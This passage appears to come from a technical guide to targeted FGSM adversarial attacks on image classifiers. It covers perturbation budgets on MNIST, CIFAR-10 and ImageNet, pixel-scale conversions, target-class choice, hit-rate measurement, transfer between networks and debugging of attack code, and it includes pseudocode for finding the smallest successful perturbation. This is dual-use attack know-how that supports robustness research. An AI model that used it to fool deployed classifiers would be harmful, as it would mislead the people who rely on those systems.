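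Papers from 2026 still test a budget of 0.3, though often as one value in a range. *Evasion Attacks* tests budgets up to 0.3. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests MNIST at 41 budgets, from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. Ismalej and colleagues chose much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255 (about 0.008 to 0.125). *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, also uses MNIST, along with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a task on training networks to resist max-norm attacks.

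### Budgets for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Budgets for other image sets are smaller, and for photographs they are much smaller:

| Image set | Numbers per image | Common ε, scale 0 to 1 | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 25.5 to 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.5 to 51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 8 |
| ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.008 to 0.063 | 2 to 16 |

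For Fashion-MNIST, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 0.1 and 0.2. Some earlier papers kept the 0.3 used for MNIST, but one of them, *Defense-GAN* (2018), reports that the noise makes the garments difficult even for a human to classify. The same perturbation size also lowers network accuracy more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, FGSM at 0.10 reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 91.0% on MNIST and from 91.2% to 47.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

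The CIFAR-10 value of 8 grey levels and the MNIST convention both come from the same paper by Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and reached an error rate of 87.15%, but their images had been preprocessed to give the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and cannot be compared directly with budgets on raw pixels. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used 16/256.

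MNIST allows larger budgets partly because a digit stays legible as long as its ink is clearly brighter than the background. In a photograph, or a picture of a grey pullover, much of the information lies in small differences between mid-tones. Noise of 0.3 can hide a difference of 0.1 between the pullover's sleeve and its body.

Attackers also need a larger ε on MNIST because each pixel adds to the predicted drop in loss, and MNIST images have fewer pixels. If the gradient entries had the same average size everywhere, a step of 0.3 on MNIST would match a step of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 and one of 0.0016 on a 224 by 224 colour image. These figures show how strongly image size matters, but they are not budgets to use, because gradients differ from one network to another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* similarly reports that, below ε = 0.3, adversarial examples transferred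 better on colour pictures of traffic signs, which have 3,072 numbers each, than on MNIST. It attributes this to the larger number of inputs.

Some recent budgets for large images are tiny. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests 42 image encoders at ε = 0.375/255, or about 0.0015, less than half a grey level. Equal budgets therefore do not imply equal difficulty. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* notes that its best MNIST model fails only when the digits have changed so much that a person might not recognise them. On CIFAR-10, people would probably still name the right class at 0.067, the paper's largest budget.

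### Nearly binary pixels and the rounding defence

MNIST images are mostly black and white, which also makes a very simple defence possible. Tramèr and colleagues found that, in an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose a program rounds every pixel to black or white before the network receives the image, with the cut-off at 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the attack can move a pixel across the cut-off only if its original value was between 0.2 and 0.8, which is true of about 47 of the 784 pixels. Every other pixel rounds to the same value as before. At ε = 0.1, only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can cross the cut-off.

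Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to a network that had never trained on adversarial examples. An iterative version of FGSM then caused an error rate of at most 11.4%. This is close to the 10.7% error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network against their strongest attack, and that network took much more computation to train.

Rounding the inputs stops many attacks within this budget, but testing with FGSM alone overstates its protection. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared a plain network, one with rounded inputs and Mądry and colleagues' network. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they computed gradients as if the rounding step were absent, and also ran attacks that need no gradient. For each image they kept the most successful attack. At ε = 0.3, the plain network had 0% accuracy,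 the rounding network 64% and the Mądry network 88%. Under FGSM alone, the figures were 4%, 77% and 93%.

Adversarial training on MNIST seems to produce something similar. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust network used only three of its 32 filters. Each had a single non-zero weight and worked as a threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. When they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple iterative attack fooled it on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adversarial training on MNIST reached good robustness with far fewer training images when the network started with a fixed thresholding layer.

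The protection is also narrow. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees, and both the rounding network and the Mądry network still classified more than 95% of them correctly. Running the iterative attack on the rotated digits cut both networks' accuracy to 65%. Accuracy dropped below 50% when the researchers also flipped five random pixels in each image.

Thresholding can also cause a different kind of mistake. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple MNIST model that thresholds its inputs and so resists changes of up to about 0.5. Changes within that range can make people assign a digit to a new class while leaving the thresholded image the same. Resistance to a large ε is a fault in such cases because the model confidently gives the old label.

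These findings limit what MNIST can show about a defence. A method that keeps accuracy high at ε = 0.3 may do little more than separate ink from background, which would not work on photographs. The training that gave Mądry and colleagues 89.3% on MNIST gave 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the budget was nearly ten times smaller. Tests of a defence on MNIST should include a network with rounded inputs for comparison, to show whether a more complicated defence does any better than rounding.

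An experimenter should also check whether the data pipeline already rounds the images, because targeted FGSM would then appear to fail for a reason unrelated to the network. The coarseness of the rounding matters too. *Evasion Attacks* reduces images to 16 grey levels, which are 0.067 apart, so a change of 0.15 easily moves a pixel to another level. This rounding raised accuracy against an iterative attack at that budget only from 32.47% to 46.56%.

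### Converting ε between pixel scales

The number for ε means nothing without the pixel scale. Software may store pixels from 0 to 1, from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1. Many MNIST programs also normalise them by subtracting the mean, 0.1307, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.3081. Subtracting the mean moves the original and the altered pixel equally, so only the division affects ε:

| Scale 0 to 1 | Scale 0 to 255 | Scale −1 to 1 | After division by 0.3081 | Largest L2 length |
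|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 8.4 |

A common error is to apply ε = 0.3 directly to normalised pixels, which changes the original pixels by only 0.3 × 0.3081, or about 0.09. For the network in *Evasion Attacks*, this would leave accuracy above 84% instead of reducing it to 1.72%. Normalisation also moves the clipping limits to −0.42 for black and 2.82 for white, so clipping normalised pixels to the range from 0 to 1 would ruin the image.

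*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* avoids both problems by converting the normalised image back to raw pixels, applying the attack and the clipping there, and normalising the result before passing it to the network. This is especially useful for colour images, where each channel has its own standard deviation and one raw budget would become three different budgets in normalised units. Another solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on raw pixels from the start.

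The last column of the table is for comparison with attacks that limit the L2 norm. If all 784 pixels move by ε, the L2 norm of the change is √784 × ε, or 28ε. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) derives the same limit for MNIST, 8.4 at ε = 0.3, and a limit of 443/255, or about 1.7, for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

The L2 length of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether the digit stays readable. Mądry and colleagues show digits altered by an iterative attack on their robust network, with perturbations of L2 length at most 4, and consider the changes large enough to mislead people too. An FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.3 can be twice as long and still leave the digit readable, because it spreads the change thinly over the whole image.

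### Clipping and 8-bit files

On MNIST, the change to an image rarely reaches the largest possible length, because clipping keeps many black and white pixels from moving. Ismalej and colleagues measured FGSM changes after clipping and found an average length of 2.63 at ε = 0.1255, against a limit of 3.51. The length would be 2.63 if about 440 of the 784 pixels moved by the full ε and the rest did not move.

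Clipping is also why the black background turns into black and grey dots and the image becomes lighter overall. The noise is easy to see at 0.3, which also makes the images easier for a detector to flag.

Because ε is only an upper limit, two attacks with the same budget can change an image by very different amounts. Ismalej and colleagues also tried a step proportional to the gradient, in which only the pixel with the largest gradient entry moves by the full ε. At ε = 8/255, their undefended network had 83.8% accuracy under this attack and 66.1% under FGSM. A paper should therefore report the attack along with the budget, and preferably the measured size of the change.

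Saving images as 8-bit files matters little at the usual MNIST budgets. At ε = 0.3, rounding changes the perturbation by less than 1%. If the limit of 0.3 is strict, the largest multiple of 1/255 within it is 76/255, or about 0.298.

Rounding matters much more for small budgets. If the original pixels are whole grey levels, a change of 0.375 levels rounds back to the original value, and the saved file contains no perturbation. Budgets such as the one in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* therefore make sense only for images kept in memory as decimal numbers. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses CIFAR-10 budgets that increase in steps of half a grey level, so an 8-bit file can represent only every second one exactly. Any experiment that stores its images should measure the success rate on the reloaded files.

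### Sweeping over budgets or searching for the smallest one

In a sweep, the experimenter attacks every image at each of several fixed budgets, such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and plots accuracy or target hit rate against ε. In a search, the experimenter looks for the smallest ε that works on each image separately, and usually reports the median of these values.

Both are cheap with FGSM, because the sign pattern does not depend on ε. One backward pass per image is enough, and each further budget costs only a forward pass. A search for the smallest targeted step can go through the grey levels in order:

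```
function smallest_eps(model, x, t, max_level=76):
    s = sign(gradient(cross_entropy(model(x), t), x))
    for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., max_level:
        x_new = clip(x - (k/255) * s, 0, 1)
        if model(x_new) gives class t:
            return k/255
    return infinity
```

If the original pixels are whole grey levels, every image in this search can be saved in an 8-bit file without loss. Trying the budgets in order is safer than repeatedly halving the interval, which could miss a budget that works in the middle of the range, because a larger step does not always work better. In the ImageNet experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, some images that fooled the network at one budget no longer did so at twice that budget.

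The main advantage of the search is that its result does not depend on one threshold. For example, Schott and colleagues built a classifier that rounds the image and compares it with a learned model of each digit. At ε = 0.3, it had 77% accuracy against all their max-norm attacks, and the Mądry network had 88%. At 0.35, the order would have been reversed. The median smallest change that caused an error was 0.44 for their classifier and 0.34 for the Mądry network, which had been trained for a budget of exactly 0.3.

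When computing the median perturbation size, Schott and colleagues count an image the model already gets wrong as 0 and a failed attack as infinity. The median is then the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, so a sweep over budgets gives a rough value for it. In the *Evasion Attacks* table, accuracy passes 50% at about ε = 0.17. A mean would not work with this rule, since a single failure would make it infinite. Leaving out the failures would make the model look weaker than it is, because only the images easy to attack would remain.

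A search with FGSM finds the smallest ε in only one direction, and a better direction may need less. Schott and colleagues measured a median smallest ε of 0.45 for the defended Mądry network with FGSM, and 0.34 when they took the best of all their max-norm attacks. For the plain network, the medians were 0.10 and 0.08. The FGSM value is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the bound was much looser for the defended network.

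A search is best for comparing the vulnerability of models or images, or for altering digits with as little visible noise as possible. A sweep is better for testing a defence that is claimed to protect up to a stated budget, or for comparing results with papers that report fixed budgets. It also suits test sets in which every image should have the same nominal strength. With a search, the strength varies from image to image, so a detector's results would mix easy and hard cases.

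On MNIST, a sweep of perturbation budgets for targeted FGSM can run from 0.05 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, with 0.4 added for a defended network. The attack may produce the target class only near the upper end of the sweep. At every budget, the experimenter should look at some of the images to check that the digits are still legible.

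## Choosing the target class and measuring how often it is reached

Targeted FGSM on an MNIST digit requires choosing one of nine wrong classes as the target, and that choice can determine whether the attack succeeds. On one MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could reach the easiest target for every image but the hardest target for none. A hit rate means little unless the reader knows how the experimenter chose the targets.

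### Five ways to pick a target

| Rule | Target for an image of a 7 | Suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next label | 8 | Quick, repeatable tests | Covers only ten of the 90 digit pairs |
| Random wrong class | Any of the nine, with equal chance | Measuring a typical hit rate | Changes between runs unless the targets are on file |
| Least likely class | The class with the lowest logit | Image sets with many similar classes | Usually gives few hits |
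| Most likely wrong class | The runner-up to the 7 | Getting hits with a small ε | Shows little about other targets |
| All nine in turn | 0 to 6, 8 and 9 | Comparing digit pairs | Nine times as many images |

The next-label rule sets the target to the true label plus 1, or to 0 when the true label is 9. Carlini and Wagner use it for the pictures that illustrate their attacks. Consecutive digits don't look especially alike, so the rule gives an arbitrary sample of ten pairs. It leaves out 7 to 6, which was the hardest pair in their experiments.

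Choosing the target at random, which Carlini and Wagner call the average case, gives a fairer average. It is less useful for comparing pairs of source and target classes, because with ten classes, 1,000 images with one random target each leave only about 11 images per pair.

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the least likely class as a target in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They consider untargeted attacks good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few, very distinct classes, but on ImageNet they wanted to avoid trivial errors such as confusing two sled-dog breeds. The class that a well-trained network rates least likely is usually very different from the true one, so an attack that reaches it causes a serious mistake, such as taking a dog for an airplane. This target can also be chosen automatically. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial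 Examples and Black-box Attacks*, wanted the same kind of mistake but picked a target by hand for each of 100 photographs.

This reason hardly applies to MNIST, where every wrong answer is a clear mistake. But the rule has another advantage in adversarial training, because it does not use the true label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on untargeted FGSM images. The network then classified 87.0% of new FGSM images correctly at ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, but only 76.6% of clean images. The researchers believe the network had learned to read the true label from the perturbation, an effect they call label leaking. With step l.l. in both training and testing, accuracy was 72.0% on adversarial images and 77.3% on clean ones. The next-label rule could leak the true label in the same way as FGSM, since its target depends on that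 label.

The most likely wrong class is often the easiest target because it has the smallest logit gap to close, but the required ε also depends on how fast the gap closes as the pixels change. Only a test of all nine targets shows for certain which are easiest and hardest.

Testing every target is practical with ten classes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a 2015 paper on a different attack, did this for 30,000 MNIST images, producing 270,000 altered ones. With targeted FGSM, this takes one forward pass and nine backward passes per image, but ImageNet would need 999 backward passes per image. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) therefore uses targeted attacks on MNIST and untargeted ones on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner instead sample 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

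### Target hit rate and misclassification rate

After a targeted attack, the network may still predict the true class, or it may predict the target class or some other wrong class. If these outcomes occur for 200, 300 and 500 of 1,000 attacked images, respectively, the target hit rate is 30% and the misclassification rate is 80%. A paper that reports only "80% success" makes the attack look far better at reaching the target than it is.

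Results on Inception v3 show how large the gap between the error rate and the target success rate can be. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, step l.l., which targets the least likely class, caused errors on 69% to 73% of images, compared with 63% to 69% for untargeted FGSM over a similar range of budgets. But when Carlini and Wagner measured how often one-step FGSM reached a random target on an Inception v3 network, it succeeded for only 2% of images, at any ε.

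Many papers use the strict measure, which counts a targeted attack as successful only if the network outputs the intended class. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) does this, as do Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, who require the target to have the highest probability of all classes. Liu and colleagues call the target hit rate the "matching rate".

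A looser measure counts a hit if the target is among the network's five most probable classes. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses it for attacks on ImageNet networks whose weights are hidden from the attacker. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the hit rate on ResNet-152, an ImageNet network, was 38% by the strict measure and 87% by the top-five measure. The looser measure would be nearly useless on MNIST, where five classes are half of the total.

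The choice of images also affects both rates. If the network already classifies a 7 as an 8, the next-label rule gives the target 8, and the attack counts as a success even if no pixel changes. The simplest remedy is to attack only images that the network classifies correctly, as Liu and colleagues do. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* similarly leaves out images whose target was among the network's top five predictions before the attack.

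Some hits happen by chance. If an attack made a classifier mislabel every MNIST image and spread the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match a random target 11% of the time. A hit rate of 10% with a misclassification rate of 90% is therefore no evidence that the attack steers images toward their targets. A better baseline is to run untargeted FGSM on the same images at the same ε and count how often the predicted class matches the assigned target. Liu and colleagues made a similar check on ImageNet with random noise, which never produced the target label.

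### Carlini and Wagner's comparison

The most informative test of targeted FGSM is still in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper. They attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST that was 99.5% accurate, a similar one for CIFAR-10 that was 80% accurate, and a pre-trained Inception v3 for ImageNet. They used the first 1,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 correctly classified images for ImageNet.

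For each image and target, they searched for the smallest ε at which one FGSM step made the network output the target, and counted a failure if no ε worked. They set no upper limit on ε, so an attack counted as a success even if it changed the image a lot. They ran the iterative version of the attack in the same way, with steps of 1/256, and added a slower max-norm attack of their own.

The table gives the share of images for which each attack reached the target, with the mean ε in brackets:

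| Images and target | One-step FGSM | Iterative version | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 100% (0.22) | 100% (0.14) | 100% (0.13) |
| MNIST, random | 42% (0.26) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.16) |
| MNIST, hardest | 0% | 100% (0.26) | 100% (0.23) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 99% (0.015) | 100% (0.0078) | 100% (0.0092) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51% (0.029) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.013) |
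| CIFAR-10, hardest | 1% (0.34) | 100% (0.023) | 100% (0.019) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) |
| ImageNet, random | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.01) | 100% (0.006) |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0% | 98% (0.03) | 100% (0.01) |

On this MNIST network, a test at a single ε, such as 0.3, would reach a random target at most 42% of the time, because the search counts a success if any ε works. The 42% rate also means that a single step can reach, on average, about four of an image's nine wrong classes. The 0% rate for the hardest target means that every image had at least one wrong class that the step could not reach, though that class could differ from image to image.

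The mean of 0.26 makes FGSM look better than it was, because it covers only the 42% of attacks that succeeded. If failed attacks counted as having an infinite ε, the median ε would be infinite, since more than half of the attacks failed. On CIFAR-10, the network's mistakes lower the means for the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner point out that a network with 80% accuracy already misclassifies 20% of the images, so those images need no change.

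The 0% in the last row is under the heading "Least Likely", but according to the text it is for the hardest of 100 randomly drawn classes. If the text is right, 0% means only that each photograph had at least one class among those 100 that the attack could not reach. The 2% for random targets is the safer figure for ImageNet, and it is low enough to rule out one-step FGSM for most targeted work on photographs.

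### Why a step can leave the true class but miss the target

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, even for strong iterative methods, because the target has to score higher than every other class. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) found this with a new attack that follows the boundary between two classes. On an ImageNet network, the attack failed on 37.0% of images at ε = 0.0006 without a target, and needed ε = 0.002 for the same failure rate with one. On an MNIST network with defensive distillation, an early defence, the median L2 length of the change to the image rose from 1.07 without a target to 2.05 with one.

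But the extra distance cannot explain why FGSM fails at every ε. The iterative attack reached the hardest MNIST targets with a mean ε of 0.26, so suitable images exist quite close to the original. FGSM does not find them because it uses the same sign pattern for every ε, so all the images it can make from one digit and one target lie on a straight line, apart from the effect of clipping.

Such a line may pass through the regions of only a few classes. Liu and colleagues perturbed a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of the ImageNet network VGG-16 and along a random direction at right angles to it. They then recorded every label that each of five networks gave in the plane spanned by these two directions. Each network gave between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

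This experiment used one photograph and an untargeted gradient, whereas a targeted gradient at least starts out towards the target. But when Liu and colleagues ran a targeted single-step attack on 100 photographs, using the gradient itself instead of its sign, it hit the target for only one photograph on each of the five networks. They report that larger changes did not help. MNIST has only ten classes, so a line is much more likely to cross the target's region, which fits Carlini and Wagner's 42%.

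The direction also becomes outdated as the image changes. Liu and colleagues found that moving the image in a direction that at first raises the probability of the true class soon leads to a wrong answer, even sooner than moving it in a random direction. They attribute this to the curvature of the loss, which means that the gradient points in a different direction after a large change. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can turn towards the target when another class gets in the way, as class C did in the four-pixel example.

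Altered images also seem to drift towards certain classes regardless of the attacker's aim. When Liu and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on VGG-16, the most common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle", given to 15% of the images. On GoogLeNet it was "prayer rug", at 12%. Both objects have busy patterns, which the noise may resemble. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network labels an all-black image a 1 and an all-white image an 8. An image altered by a large step that brightens much of the background might therefore be labelled an 8 more often than other digits, although nobody tested this in these experiments.

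### Easy and hard digit pairs

Carlini and Wagner attacked one image of each digit, targeting each of the nine other digits. Turning the 7 into a 6 needed the most visible change, both in the max-norm attack and in the attack that changes as few pixels as possible.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* tests all 90 pairs of starting and target digits, using 10,000 test images. Its attack picks two pixels at a time and turns them fully white until the network outputs the target or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. It reached the target in 97% of cases. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy.

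Much of this pattern probably comes from the attack, which can add ink but not remove it. Extra ink can make a 1 look more like an 8, but it can't turn an 8 into a 1. FGSM can both brighten and darken pixels, so different pairs may be easy or hard for it. The same paper also reports an attack that only removes ink, with a lower success rate of 64.7%.

Making a network mistake one class for another can be easier than the reverse. On CIFAR-10, *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* found that changing a single pixel often turned a ship into an airplane, but seldom an airplane into a ship. The difficulty of a target class also varies between networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked networks that classify CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. On a ResNet, its attack hit the target "bicycle" for 95.3% of images but "road" for only 14.6%. On a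 vision transformer, a different type of network, it hit "road" for 93.1%. The paper suggests that networks recognise some classes by colours or other broad features that an adversarial change can hardly imitate.

An experimenter who needs to know which pairs of true digit and target are difficult for targeted FGSM should therefore measure them on the network being attacked. The hit rates fit naturally in a table with ten rows for the true digits and ten columns for the targets. Testing 1,000 images with all nine targets gives about 100 images per cell, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

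### Whether the images fool a second network

One-step images are better at fooling a second network than their weakness on the first would suggest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made images on one of four Inception networks and tested them on the other three. Two of the four differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers used ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and kept only images that had fooled the first network. They then counted how many the second network also got wrong:

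| Attack | Share that also fooled a second network | Error rate on a second network, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 47% to 59% | 45% to 55% |
| Untargeted iterative attack | 30% to 46% | 40% to 51% |
| Iterative attack on the least likely class | 9% to 15% | 27% to 35% |

The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the network it was computed on for at least 99% of images, compared with 62% to 70% for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks are fitted too closely to one network's parameters. Judging by the middle row, the number of steps explains only part of the drop, and the choice of target also matters. The paper does not report how well step l.l. transfers, which would have separated the two causes.

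The last column includes images that a network would get wrong without any attack. These networks misclassify roughly 22% of clean images, so most of the 27% to 35% in the bottom row is ordinary error.

All these figures count any wrong answer from the second network as a success. Liu and colleagues measured how often the second network also gives the target label. They first made targeted images with a slow optimisation method. The network used to make the images gave the target label every time, but the other four networks gave it for between 0% and 4% of the images. For targeted single-step images, the rate on the other networks was at most 2%.

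Different networks often have similar boundaries around the true class, which is why untargeted images transfer. The classes beyond those boundaries differ much more from network to network. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients for the same image are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01 to 0.04. A step that moves an image towards "airplane" in one network therefore barely moves it towards that class in another.

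The target label transfers much better if the attacker uses several networks at once to make the images. Using the optimisation method on four networks, Liu and colleagues hit the target on a fifth in 11% to 46% of cases. Single-step methods did not improve with more networks, and the sign version still hit the target in at most 1% of cases. The team also sent images made with the optimisation method to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. By the researchers' own judgement, 76% of the images made using four networks received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target.

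Transfer is easier on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the training images and attacked the first with an L2 method that lets the attacker set the minimum lead of the target's logit over all others. As this minimum rose from 0 to 20, the share of images that transferred to the second network climbed steadily to nearly 100%. FGSM has no such setting, and in many of its successes the target's lead is probably too small for the image to transfer.

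Later work confirmed that targeted transfer is rare for ordinary methods. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), the expected rate of targeted transfer averaged 0.02 and did not exceed 0.6 for any starting image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that targeted images transferred much better if the first network had been adversarially trained, and were largely ineffective otherwise.

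The largest recent comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which used the ImageNet network ResNet-50 to make adversarial images at ε = 16/255. In the untargeted setting, one-step FGSM still transferred better than the plain iterative attack, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% of images compared with 36.5%. Adding momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step, raised the iterative attack's rate to 57.9%, and newer methods do far better.

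Targeted attacks have improved even more. The best method in the comparison, L2T, takes 300 steps and alters the image in various ways before computing each gradient. Its published average of 56.6% includes a 100% success rate on ResNet-50 itself. On the seven other undefended networks, its success rate ranges from 41.5% to 93.6% and averages 78%. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for targets generally beat untargeted designs, although L2T is an untargeted design.

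This progress does not extend to networks with adversarial training, where L2T succeeded on 0.2% of images. That figure helps show that the tables count only images classified as the target class, although the paper's formula for success includes any wrong answer. Untargeted attacks score about 40% or more on the same defended network, so 0.2% can only be a target hit rate. One method, OPS, scores 45.2% there with a target, which is so close to the untargeted results that its figure may count any error.

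None of these advances applies to targeted FGSM, which takes one step on one network, so a set of targeted images is of limited use once the network changes. If an experimenter retrains a classifier, even with the same architecture and data, some of the old images will probably still fool it, but the experimenter has to measure the target hit rate again, preferably on new images.

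## Finding out why the attack fails, and what to run instead

When targeted FGSM rarely produces the target class, the cause may be a bug, misleading gradients from the network, or the limits of a single step. Bugs are the quickest to rule out. Misleading gradients take more tests to find, and they matter most when evaluating a defence, because a network that resists a single-step attack can look robust when it isn't.

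### Coding faults and their symptoms

Four faults leave recognisable traces in the results:

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Plus sign in front of ε | The loss for the target rises | Reverse the sign at a small ε and compare the losses |
| True label passed as the target | Hit rate near 100%, but fewer errors than on clean images | Compare the targets with the true labels |
| Softmax applied twice | With ten classes, every loss lies between 1.46 and 2.46 | Add up the outputs that go into the loss; logits rarely sum to 1 |
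| Dropout left on | Results change between runs and clean accuracy is too low | Run the same image through the network twice |

Using a plus sign in the update has the same effect as leaving a library's targeted mode off. In the four-pixel example at ε = 0.1, this mistake raises the loss for class B from 2.43 to 3.15, while the correct step lowers it to 1.83.

Passing the true label as the target is a harder mistake to notice because the loss still falls as it should. The step makes the network more confident in the right answer, so a program that counts how many images receive the "target" label reports a nearly perfect success rate.

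The double softmax usually happens because the network ends in a softmax layer and the loss function applies softmax again. PyTorch's cross-entropy function, for example, takes logits and applies softmax itself, so it processes the network's probabilities as if they were logits. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so with ten classes the loss cannot fall below log(e + 9) − 1 ≈ 1.46, even if the network gives the target class a probability of 1.

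This fault also changes the direction of the step. The gradient passes back through the network's own softmax, which scales the effect of each logit by the probability of its class. If a ten-class network gives the true class a probability near 1, the weight on raising the target's logit is about 1.15 times the target's probability. The weight on raising any other wrong class's logit is about 0.15 times that class's probability. The step therefore puts more weight on the runner-up than on the target if the runner-up is more than about eight times as likely. The attack may cause many misclassifications but few into the target class, and with a very confident network the gradient may round to zero.

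Dropout sets a random part of a layer's values to zero during training. If it stays on during the attack, each gradient is computed with a different set of values zeroed. In training mode, batch normalisation layers also rescale each image's values using the other images in the batch, so one image's gradient depends on the others. Switching the network to evaluation mode turns dropout off and removes this dependence.

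### Misprinted formulas

Some published formulas contain the sign error. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (Liao, 2018) and *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) both print the step towards the least likely class with a plus sign. Code that follows either formula moves the image away from the class that the network was already least likely to choose. Lin and colleagues give this formula for their training images, but their program may use a different sign. Liao's experiments use a randomised version with "least likely" in its name, but its formula has the true label and a plus sign, which makes the attack untargeted.

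Published formulas for iterative attacks contain mistakes too. Carlini and Wagner's formula starts from an image of zeros instead of x. The formula in You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025) keeps each new image within ε of the previous image instead of the original, so ten steps of 0.1 could move a pixel by 1.0 when ε is 0.3. The text of both papers describes the method correctly, so comparing a formula with the surrounding text before coding it can catch such mistakes.

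### Checks on the attack itself

A few checks on a batch of images will catch most of these faults:

```
function check_attack(model, x, y, t, eps):
    x_small = targeted_fgsm(model, x, t, 0.001)
    x_adv   = targeted_fgsm(model, x, t, eps)
    x_noise = clip(x + eps * random_signs, 0, 1)

    check: t differs from y for every image
    check: loss(x_small, t) < loss(x, t) for nearly every image
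    check: largest |x_adv - x| is at most eps + 0.000001
    check: every pixel of x_adv lies between 0 and 1
    check: mean loss(x_adv, t) is far below mean loss(x_noise, t)
```

The loss check uses a tiny ε because the linear approximation is most accurate there, so the actual drop should be close to the predicted one. If the loss falls at 0.001 but not at 0.1, the code is probably right and the loss is too curved for the larger step. If the loss does not fall even at 0.001, the sign, the label or the gradient is wrong. The small allowance in the third check is for rounding error.

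One way to test whether the gradient is useful is to compare the attack with noise of the same size but random signs. Kurakin and colleagues give the formula x + ε·sign(N), where N holds one normally distributed random number per pixel. Loss is a more informative comparison than hit rate, because both hit rates may be close to zero when an attack is failing. If the noise lowers the loss for the target class as much as the attack does, the gradient carries no useful information.

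Once the code passes, the next test is a targeted iterative attack with the same budget. If it reaches the target on most images, the network's gradients are useful and the single step is too weak. This happened with the undefended MNIST network in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. If the iterative attack fails too, the network may be robust at this budget, or both attacks may be failing because its gradients are misleading.

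### Vanished gradients in distilled networks

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, stops many attacks by making gradients vanish. It changes the softmax formula by dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature T, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. A second network of the same shape is then trained to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. The defender uses the second network at T = 1 to classify new images.

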